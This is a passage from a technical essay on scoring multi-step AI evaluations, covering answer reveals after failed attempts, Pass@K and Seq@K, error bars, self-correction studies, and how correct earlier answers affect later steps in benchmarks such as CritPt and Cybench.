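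In a strict version of this rule, a step would count only if the model had solved every step it depends on. For a chain, that gives the same score as ending the run at the first failure, which is 25.6% for the five boxes. An evaluator who records each reveal can therefore calculate both scores from the same runs, ignoring everything after the first reveal to get the stricter one. This works only if expecting a reveal didn't change the model's earlier attempts. An evaluator who ended each run at the first failure can calculate only the stricter score, because there is no data from the later steps.

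On some tasks, a grader can credit later steps without a reveal. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and counted a step as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. By the same rule, a model that carries 64 from box 2 and enters 384 at box 3 has multiplied by six correctly, even if the 64 is wrong. The grader must be able to work out the right response to a wrong input, which is easy for a sum but often impossible for a half-broken program.

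Credit rules can change rankings even when no model gets help. The strict score in *SlopCodeBench* requires a program to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, while the core score requires only the main functions in the specification to work. GLM 5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the strict score, 9.7% to 7.1%, but loses on the core score, 40.3% to 57.7%.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests search agents on vague questions, which a simulated user clarifies if the agent asks. The order of two models also depends on the measure here. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes 57.6% of checkpoints and Claude Opus 4.7 passes 57.0%, but Opus gets more final answers right, 39.8% to 35.5%. With 211 questions, the 0.6-point lead is too small to rank them by checkpoints.

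### When the assumptions fail

The formula for within-K accuracy assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it overestimates accuracy when steps differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 5% chance per attempt at half of the steps and a 45% chance at the other half. Its first-attempt accuracy is still 25%, but its within-K accuracy is 48.8% rather than the 57.8% the formula gives, because most of the repeated attempts are at hard steps, where they rarely succeed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the error is always an overestimate and grows as difficulties spread further apart. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for repeated security tests.

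Feedback can instead raise unassisted completion above the figure for independent attempts. *Seq@K* (2026) contrasts Pass@K, where attempts are independent, with its own measure, Seq@K, where each attempt can use feedback from earlier ones. A model guessing among four options has a 25% chance of succeeding on its first try. Its chance of succeeding within three tries is 75% if it never repeats a rejected option, but stays at 25% if it always repeats its first answer. Over five such steps, unassisted completion would be 23.7% in the first case, 0.1% in the second, and 6.5% if the attempts were independent.

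Differences in difficulty can also make estimates of unassisted completion wrong when they are calculated from an average success rate. In the mixture of easy and hard puzzles, multiplying the average rate of 57.8% across the steps gives an estimate of 6.5%, but the model finishes 29.6% of the puzzles because it finishes many of the easy ones. When difficulty varies between steps of the same chain, the calculation overestimates completion. B's average rate of 75% gives an estimate of 0.75⁴ = 31.6%, but B finishes 21.9% of its runs. Multiplying average step rates could therefore underestimate or overestimate the danger of a complete attack.

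The second assumption is that a revealed answer leaves the model in the same position as an answer it found. Later success rises if the reveal also teaches a method, and falls if the failed attempts in the record mislead the model. If the success rate right after a revealed step is 75% instead of 57.8%, the share of boxes solved with reveals rises from 57.8% to 62.9%. If the rate is 40%, the share falls to 50.9%. Reveals can't affect unassisted completion or the score from runs that end at the first failure, because both depend only on what happened before the first reveal.

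Sinha and colleagues found evidence that errors in a model's history lower its accuracy on later turns. They gave models an invented history of the running-total task with a chosen share of wrong answers, and accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as that share rose. Accuracy also fell in larger models, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, so the effect may be small in current reasoning models. The experiment altered histories and did not test revealing answers after a failure.

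In the physics benchmark from *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), almost all of the ten models tested gained from oracle carryover. That comparison measures the value of correct inputs, but it can't establish whether an answer revealed after three failures is as useful as one the model worked out.

Success rates can also depend on how long the whole task is. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous value by one number and adds another. The model got the first 24 values right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in 573 of 800 when the same task continued to 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Success rates from short tasks would therefore overstate completion on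 long ones.

Zhao also presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task that started from the correct 24th value, and the error rate fell to that of the short task. This setup resembles oracle carryover with a cleared record. A reveal in the middle of a run keeps the long prompt and all earlier work in the context, so it might not lower the error rate as much.

### Error bars

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score tends to fall from the value that unlimited testing would give. The usual formula treats every graded item as independent, so it would count 100 runs of the five boxes as 500 observations. But steps in the same run are not independent, because they share a puzzle, a record and any earlier mistakes.

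Ending the run at the first failure makes the step scores dependent even if every attempt is independent, because every step after a failure scores zero. For the score of 25.6%, treating 500 steps as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, but the correct figure is 3.0. The 95% interval should therefore extend 5.9 points on either side instead of 3.8.

Reveals remove this source of dependence, but not the dependence that comes from differences between puzzles. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the standard correction from survey sampling. The variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

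1 + ρ(m − 1),

where *m* is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between two items in the same group. In the mixture of easy and hard puzzles, ρ is 0.42 and each run has five steps, so the factor is 2.7. The 500 steps are worth about 185 independent ones, and the standard error of the 57.8% score with reveals rises from 2.2 points to 3.6.

Corrections on real evaluations can be larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and got 3.05 times the naive figure. Miller's formula starts from the naive variance and adds a term for every pair of items in the same group. The term is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. For a chain of steps, the group is the run, or the puzzle if the model attempts each puzzle several times.

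Another method is to draw whole runs at random from the results, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times to see how much the score varies. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which tests ways of detecting errors in agents' work, draws whole runs because the steps in a run are correlated, and repeats the process 1,000 times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, also resamples whole groups.

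Repeating the same puzzles reduces the standard error much less than adding new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variance into a part due to differences between tasks and a part due to chance within each task. Repeating tasks reduces only the second part. In the earlier example of easy and hard puzzles, attempting 100 different puzzles once each gives a standard error of 3.6 points. Attempting 20 puzzles five times each gives 7.4 points, and unlimited attempts at those 20 would lower it only to 7.2.

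A comparison between two models can be more precise if both attempt the same puzzles. Miller recommends calculating the difference in score on each item and basing the error bar on those differences, which removes much of the variation in difficulty that the models share. For A and B, that means calculating one difference per puzzle, averaged over its steps and runs, rather than one per step.

With few runs, the usual methods can fail even after the correction for groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that both the ordinary and the grouped intervals were too narrow. These methods are especially likely to fail for unassisted completion, which yields only one result per run and is often close to zero. A model that finishes 6.5% of its runs has a 26% chance of finishing none of 20, and the usual formula then gives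 0% with a standard error of zero. For that result, the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend when results are independent, is 0% to 16%. For grouped results, such as the steps of a chain, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ.

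## How much do retries raise a score before any answer is revealed?

A harness that reveals an answer after K failures first gives the model K − 1 chances to try again. These retries alone can raise a score a great deal. In the five-box example, the model that opens 25% of boxes on its first try opens 57.8% within three tries, before the harness reveals any codes. Such a gain can come from the extra tries, from learning that earlier tries were wrong, and from anything else in the harness's replies. Experiments varying one of these at a time can show how much each contributes.

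### Pass@K and Seq@K

Pass@K measures the effect of extra tries alone, because each of its K attempts starts from the same prompt, without the others in view. It averages the within-K formula from the five-box example over N tasks, where pᵢ is the chance of solving task i on one attempt:

Pass@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ].

The evaluator doesn't know pᵢ and has to work from *n* samples, of which *c* are correct. Putting c/n straight into the formula gives a result that is too low on average when K is above 1. The standard estimator, which *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses to compare ways of training models, is

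1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It gives the share of all possible sets of K samples that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples and K = 3, the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 53.3%, while c/n would have given 48.8%.

In Seq@K, each attempt can instead use the feedback on earlier ones, and the run stops at the first success. If pᵢ(t) is the chance that attempt t succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, then

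Seq@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ(1))(1 − pᵢ(2)) … (1 − pᵢ(K))].

If earlier attempts and feedback make no difference, every pᵢ(t) equals pᵢ, and Seq@K equals Pass@K. A Seq@K score can't be interpreted unless the evaluator reports what feedback the model received. When a harness answers each failure with "wrong code", the accuracy within K attempts on a step is Seq@K with verdicts as feedback, and subtracting Pass@K at the same K gives the improvement from the verdicts.

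### What a verdict gives away

A verdict helps a guesser most when there are few possible answers. On the four-option question described earlier, a guesser who never repeats a rejected option scores 75% within three tries, compared with 57.8% for independent guesses. With *m* options and *K* tries, avoiding rejected options gives a score of *K*/*m*, which is 100% for two tries at a yes-or-no question but 0.3% for three tries at a three-digit lock.

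Elimination also narrows the gap between models' scores. Suppose a model that misses a four-option question guesses at random among the remaining options. Within three tries, it will fail a third of the questions it first got wrong. Two models that start at 40% and 80% will therefore finish at 80% and 93.3%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to about 13.

When there are too many possible answers to eliminate one by one, learning that an answer is wrong can still rule out the method that produced it. For example, a model that entered 61 at box 2 because 61 is the largest prime factor can infer from "wrong code" that it misread the card, but this helps only if the model can think of another reading.

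Results for small Llama models in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) fit this pattern. The harness reported when an answer was wrong, but not where the error was. On GPQA, a four-option science test, LLaMA-8B rose from 21% to 61% or 67%, depending on the correction method. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, it rose from 9% to 20% or 25%. Taking the most common of ten answers, without any verdicts, gave 31% on GPQA and 21% on AIME. The comparison is loose, since a majority vote submits only one answer, but verdicts seem to have helped far more on GPQA, where wrong options can be eliminated. Starting from 21% on GPQA, guessing among the remaining options would raise the score to 47% after one retry and 74% after two.

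However, models don't always eliminate options that they've been told are wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten tries at each question, and on multiple-choice tests they often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options. Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% on GPQA when its only feedback was "The answer is wrong!", though systematic elimination would have brought it to 100% by the fourth try. It reached 96.5% when GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, wrote feedback on each mistake with the final answer masked.

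Jiang and colleagues also sampled 25 answers at each retry and discarded any that the harness had already rejected. Scores rose on both multiple-choice and open questions. An evaluator can therefore raise within-K accuracy by blocking repeated answers, without revealing anything more about the correct answer. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may need this help less.

### How recent models use feedback

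Yen and colleagues proposed Seq@K in October 2026. They ran 16 models on seven benchmark variants and compared independent attempts with sequential ones, usually up to five of each. Between sequential attempts, the model received a verdict, the grader's raw output or a model's critique. No run ended by revealing the answer, so the study measures only the retries that would come before a reveal.

The coding results separate the effects most clearly. On these tasks, the raw output included up to two failed tests, along with each test's expected output. The scores below are the share of tasks solved within five attempts.

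| Benchmark and model | Independent attempts | With verdicts | With test details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro: Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| MBPP Pro: DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| MBPP Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| MBPP Pro: Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| HumanEval Pro: Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| HumanEval Pro: DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
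| HumanEval Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| HumanEval Pro: Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Verdicts alone added 17 points to Sonnet 4.6's score on MBPP Pro and 26 on HumanEval Pro. There are too many possible programs to find a correct one by elimination, so Sonnet probably improved because it can work out for itself why its code failed, which is the explanation Yen and colleagues give. DeepSeek and Qwen gained at most 3.3 points from verdicts alone.

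Some models also wasted retries by resubmitting the same answer. On coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet and Gemini. In one task, the tests called a function that the instructions never named, and the feedback showed the name. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen remarked on the mismatch in its fourth attempt but kept the old name, then resubmitted its first attempt as its fifth.

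That task was broken, since a model could pass it on the first try only by guessing the name. Yen and colleagues found 15 such tasks among 100 and left them out of the scores above. When models get feedback, a broken task like this can be mistaken for a test of revision skill, so evaluators should closely examine any step that models almost never solve at first but often solve on a retry.

Feedback can widen or narrow the differences between models. On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst model was 10.8 points with independent attempts, 29.2 with verdicts and 51.7 with test details, so the details accounted for much of the increase. On MBPP Pro, the gap grew from 18.5 points to 31.1, but the 95% interval for that change includes zero. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions, the gap fell from 33.3 points to 6.7 when the harness told models which requirements they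 had failed. With that feedback, every model solved at least 93% of the 30 tasks, so their scores could not differ by much. Sonnet 4.6 went from last of seven models to a tie for first.

A model's gain from independent retries was a poor predictor of its gain from feedback. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, final scores under the two protocols had a rank correlation of 0.68, mostly because both start from the same first-attempt ability. The correlation between the gains from attempts two to five was −0.08. A modest relationship is still possible, because the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31 and 11 of the pairs gained nothing from independent retries. The calculation also left out coding and verdict-only runs, so it provides little evidence about harnesses that reply only "wrong".

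For that case, the best evidence outside coding comes from CLBench DKR, where models apply specialist knowledge and must meet a long list of requirements. Yen and colleagues measured the share of requirements failed on a model's first attempt that its best later attempt met. They call this criterion repair.

| What the model received before retrying | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
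| Its earlier answers and a verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the grading rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the grading rubric | 73.8% |

Retrying after a verdict was no better than starting over here, because a verdict doesn't show which of perhaps 18 requirements the answer failed. Retrying after a critique was better only when the critic knew what the grader would check. The gain therefore came from information about the grading, which makes that kind of critique a hint. If a harness returns such critiques after each failure, its within-K accuracy is an assisted score, even if it never reveals an answer.

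Success also depends on how the harness stores earlier attempts. When Yen and colleagues replaced the full record with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but hardly changed on coding or AdvancedIF.

### Stopping on the correct answer

For a time, research meant to show that models could find and repair their own mistakes gave misleading results, because its harnesses used the correct answer with little mention of it. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, had a model answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and then revise it. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 78.0% to 85.4%. But the harness compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. Although the model never saw the correct answer, this rule meant that it could not change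 a right answer to a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues disclosed that, without the check, their method matched ordinary prompting on half of the reasoning tests and did worse on the rest.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents wrote a reflection after each failed trial and kept it for the next one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the harness told the agent whether its answer matched the correct one and let it retry until it had failed three times in a row on a question. Accuracy rose by 20 points on 100 questions. Agents that retried without reflecting solved none of the questions they had first missed, so extra tries alone don't explain the gain. The gain still depended on checking answers against a key, which someone asking a real question wouldn't have. In the paper's simulated household tasks, a simple rule triggered reflection without an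 answer key, for example when the agent kept repeating an action.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the answer key had contributed. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to two rounds of critique and revision, first using the correct answer to decide when to stop and then without it. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA (a five-option test of everyday knowledge) and 100 from HotpotQA. GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each of the first two datasets and 100 from HotpotQA.

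| Model and test | First answer | Stopping on the correct answer | Two rounds, no stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell sharply because the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems led it to switch from a right answer to a plausible wrong one.

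Huang and colleagues then replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options, still using the answer key to decide when to stop. Guessing reached 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 91.0% for GPT-4 after two rounds, and 100% for both after four. GPT-4's own revisions had reached only 85.5%, so they were worse than guessing. Evaluators who allow retries on multiple-choice steps should calculate the same baseline, which they can do from the first-attempt accuracy.

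They also objected that two rounds of self-correction take five calls to the model instead of one. A fair comparison would be with another method that uses the same number of calls, such as a majority vote over several answers.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested GPT-4 on 100 graph-colouring puzzles, in which linked points must have different colours. GPT-4 solved 16 with a single answer. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a program that checked the colouring, it solved about 40, and a bare "not correct" worked nearly as well as a full list of the errors. It also solved 40 when given 15 independent tries at each puzzle, so the feedback added nothing beyond the extra tries.

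Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They classed the reasoning experiments of Kim and colleagues and the HotpotQA experiments of Shinn and colleagues as unrealistic, because those experiments relied on correct answers that a real application wouldn't have. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. Self-correction worked when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, such as running the code, and on some tasks where answers were unusually easy to check.

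The 2023 conclusion about self-correction was right for the models of its time but is now too broad, because newer models do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers with no outside feedback and no stopping rule based on the answer. Pooled over the models, scores rose on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT, a type of logic puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the same model's score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

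An evaluation harness can still reasonably stop on the correct answer, since it already has the answer and can't apply an attempt limit without grading each attempt. But the resulting score describes a model working with a perfect checker. That is realistic for a lock, which opens only for the right code, or for a program with a complete set of tests, but not for a legal question or a medical diagnosis, where nobody would stop the model at its first correct answer.

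### Credit for any attempt or only for the last

A harness that stops at the first success gives credit for any correct attempt. One that lets the model continue can count only the last attempt, which can produce a very different score. In one version of the graph-colouring experiment, GPT-4 checked its own answers. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 puzzles, but it did not recognise any of these as correct and usually replaced them with wrong ones. Its score is 40% if any correct attempt counts and 1% if only the last attempt does.

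The same choice can change which model ranks first. Stav and colleagues report how often revisions turned wrong answers right and right answers wrong, which is enough to calculate both scores. These are the results for two models on the multiple-choice BBEH questions.

| Model | First answer | Last answer | Either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

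DeepSeek leads by 8 points when only the last answer is scored, while Haiku leads by almost 2 when either answer can earn credit. Haiku switches more often both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and giving credit for any correct attempt rewards the first kind of switch without penalizing the second. On SAT, the scoring rule makes little difference because models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

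Credit for the last attempt is the better choice if a user would simply accept the model's final answer. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for questions about images that arrive piece by piece over several turns. An early correct answer doesn't count if the model later changes or withdraws it. Each conversation has only one graded answer, so longer conversations don't get extra chances. Credit for any attempt suits tasks where something other than the model can recognise success.

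When a step has several requirements, the evaluator also has to decide whether a single attempt must meet them all. In a run that Yen and colleagues describe, GPT-5.2 made five attempts at a podcast review with 18 requirements. The attempts failed four, three, two, one and one requirements, respectively. Fixing one failure tended to cause another, and the last attempt failed a requirement that the fourth had met. Each requirement was met in at least one attempt, so an evaluator who credited requirements separately across attempts would give the run full marks even though no attempt met all 18.

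### The choice of K

A larger attempt limit helps most when a model has some chance of solving many steps, and least when it solves each step either every time or never. In the earlier comparison, a model that always solves half of the steps and never the rest fell behind one with a 25% chance per try when three tries were allowed. At K = 2, the first model would still have led by 50% to 43.8%.

Something similar appears in results from CLBench DKR, where the leader changes as K grows.

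| Model | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 3.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash leads at K = 2 and is last at K = 5. This ranking isn't fair, because Opus and GPT-5.2 wrote their own critiques and could see the rubric while doing so, whereas the other models received questions from GPT-5.2, and because one task is worth 3.3 points. Still, a limit of two attempts would have hidden most of Opus's gain from retries.

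Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, clearly raises first-attempt accuracy, but researchers have argued about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally. In the second case, the original model should catch up if K, the number of tries, is large enough. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with GRPO, a common method, led the original model by 23.3 points at K = 1 but by only 6.7 at K = 32. A second method, AGRO, was 2.5 points ahead of GRPO at K = 1 and level with it at K = 32.

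More tries don't always let a model trained without reinforcement learning catch up with one trained with it. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares two such versions of a model that writes formal specifications for programs. After 256 tries, the version without reinforcement learning had solved 85.7% of the problems, fewer than the other version solved in eight. *RSPO* (2025) argues that researchers should agree on K, the number of tries, before they debate whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning at all.

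Large values of K also reward lucky guesses when there are few possible answers. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the gain from reinforcement learning on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 8.3% at K = 8 to 1.2% at K = 128, and attributes the drop to the small range of possible answers. On a set of coding problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, the gain was still 5% at K = 128.

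Evaluation harnesses usually allow far fewer tries, and the first few seem to matter most. Jiang and colleagues found that scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds of feedback and then more slowly. A few attempts can also be enough to choose a model for longer use. When Yen and colleagues picked the best of four models using ten HumanEval Pro tasks with three sequential attempts each, their choice solved 96.8% of new tasks within five attempts. The models picked using five independent attempts solved 70.8%.

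If the harness reveals the answer after K failed tries, K also determines how much help the model gets on later steps. A model with an independent 25% chance per try needs an average of 3.8 reveals over the five boxes if K is 1, 2.1 if K is 3, and 1.2 if K is 5. With a higher limit, the model solves more boxes itself, but each reveal follows a longer record of wrong attempts.

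## How do models perform on later steps when given the correct earlier answers?

Revealing an answer after K failures is useful only if the model can use it on later steps. Most of the evidence on whether models can do so comes from oracle carryover, in which every model gets the correct earlier answers. Comparing oracle carryover with self-carryover on the same steps shows how much a model's earlier mistakes lower its later performance.

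### The same physics problems with and without earlier answers

The physics benchmark CritPt makes this comparison directly. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges and divided each into two to four checkpoints. The challenges resemble warm-up problems for a new graduate student. One is a public example, so the test set has 70 challenges and 187 checkpoints. The problems are unpublished, and the answers are mostly precise numbers or long formulas that a model is unlikely to guess.

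In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, each model worked through a challenge's checkpoints in order, in one conversation. Under self-carryover, the model had only its own earlier output. Under oracle carryover, the harness gave it the correct answer to each checkpoint before asking the next, whether or not the model had solved it. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | Own earlier answers | Correct earlier answers | Change (points) | Calculated change on later checkpoints |
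|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), code and web search | 21.4% | 24.5% | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5 (high), code | 20.0% | 23.9% | +3.9 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 15.3% | 20.0% | +4.7 | +7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 9.1% | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| o3 (high) | 7.4% | 10.6% | +3.2 | +5.1 |
| o4-mini (high) | 5.6% | 7.1% | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 4.6% | +0.5 | +0.8 |
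| Claude Opus 4 | 2.6% | 3.0% | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 2.6% | 3.7% | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 2.2% | 2.1% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.7% | 1.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The last column is not a published result but a calculation that multiplies each change by 187/117. Oracle carryover can't affect the first checkpoint of a challenge, because there is no earlier answer to supply. Any gain comes from the other 187 − 70 = 117 checkpoints, so the average over all 187 understates the effect on those checkpoints.

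Even the corrected gain is modest. With correct earlier answers, GPT-5 (high) solved 20.0% of the checkpoints, or about 37. If all 37 were among the 117 later checkpoints, it still failed 68% of those 117. A wrong answer to the previous checkpoint therefore did not cause most of its failures on later ones.

For GPT-5 (high), this setting is close to a harness that reveals the answer after a single failure. The model can have solved at most 37 of the 117 checkpoints that precede another one, so at least 68% of the answers it received followed a wrong answer of its own. A reveal after three failures might have a different effect, because the model would have two more wrong attempts and several verdicts in its record.

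With correct earlier answers, o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only change near the top of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by less than a point when both models used their own answers, and o3 led by 1.5 points, or about three checkpoints, when both had the correct ones. This is weak evidence of a real difference. The declines for Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-4o are even smaller. Under a stricter measure, which counts a checkpoint only if the model solves it in at least four of the five runs, GPT-5 (high) rose from 20 checkpoints to 29, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Llama-4 Maverick each lost one.

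### Errors in the physics problems

These models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on CritPt's full challenges. GPT-5 (high) solved 5.7% of them without tools. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 35.7% on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page, which reports results for the original 70 challenges. Models attempt the full challenges without checkpoints, so these scores don't show how much current models gain from correct earlier answers.

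The scores also seem to be far too low. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges, found errors in 21, repaired 19 of those and dropped two. GPT-5.6-Sol, which had scored 32.3% on Artificial Analysis's test, scored 87.5% on the remaining 54 challenges.

The flawed problems explain only a small part of that difference. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges when the reviewers graded it against answers they had derived themselves. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Tools may also have helped, since GPT-5.6-Sol had them in the reviewers' runs and Artificial Analysis uses no agent harness. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the review and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. Sous (2026) adds in *Is Physics Dead?* that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no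 better than GPT-5.6-Sol on the public leaderboard, as one would expect if faulty grading were holding scores down. CritPt's creators have since released a revised version.

The review covered whole challenges, not checkpoints, but similar faults in the checkpoints would distort the carryover comparison. If the grader rejected half of all correct answers, it would halve both scores and the gap between them, so the true gain for GPT-5 (high) could be well above 4.7 points. Wrong answers in the key would also reduce the measured gain, because the harness would pass them to the model as correct.

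Ambiguous questions could have the opposite effect. One challenge asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying a convention that changes the result by a factor of four. If a checkpoint had the same fault, a model could reason correctly and still get an answer that doesn't match the key. Supplying the intended answer would reveal the convention, and the model's score on the next checkpoint might rise. The gain would look like recovery from a mistake, but it would come from clarifying the question.

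### Guiding questions in Cybench

Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks from 2024, includes a comparison that looks similar but is closer to a test of hints. In unguided runs, the agent gets only the overall task. In guided runs, it works through the ordered questions described earlier, and its answer to the last one decides whether the task counts as completed. Zhang and colleagues report the share of tasks that agents completed in each kind of run, and the average share of questions that agents answered correctly in guided runs.

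| Model | Tasks completed unguided | Tasks completed with guidance | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
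| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the most tasks alone, GPT-4o completed the most with guidance, and o1-preview answered the most questions. The differences in completion are small, since a gap of 2.5 percentage points is only one task. With guidance, Llama 3.1 405B completed three more tasks and GPT-4o two more, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral and Gemini 1.5 Pro each completed one fewer. Across all eight models, the total rose from 31 to 35 out of 320.

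Guidance probably didn't harm the three models that did worse. Each model had one attempt at each task, so completing one fewer task with guidance could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with four agent designs, counting the best of three attempts. Guidance raised completion in six of those eight comparisons and never lowered it. In the single-attempt runs, no unguided agent completed a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with guidance GPT-4o completed one that had taken 52 minutes.

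These gains are hard to attribute to correct earlier answers. The harness can add context about previous questions, which would bring guided runs closer to oracle carryover if that context included the answers. But the questions also help on their own, because they break the task into parts and sometimes contain the answer to an earlier question. Guided agents also had more turns on many tasks. An unguided agent could take 15 turns in total, while a guided one could take five per question, or 25 on a task with five questions. Finally, the agent's memory held only the original prompt and the last three turns, so an unguided agent could lose track of an early discovery that a later question would have brought back to its attention.

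A cleaner test would give both groups the same questions and the same number of turns, but supply the correct earlier answers to only one group.

### Which models gain the most

In CritPt, some of the strongest models gained the most. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (Xu, Li and Ma, 2026) found the reverse in an experiment with images. Models received 16 images: a codebook that assigned a two-letter code to each colour and each head shape, a picture of two characters holding objects, and 14 distractors. They had to find the two characters described in the question (for example, the one holding a cup), identify each one's colour and head shape, look up the codes and give them in the right order.

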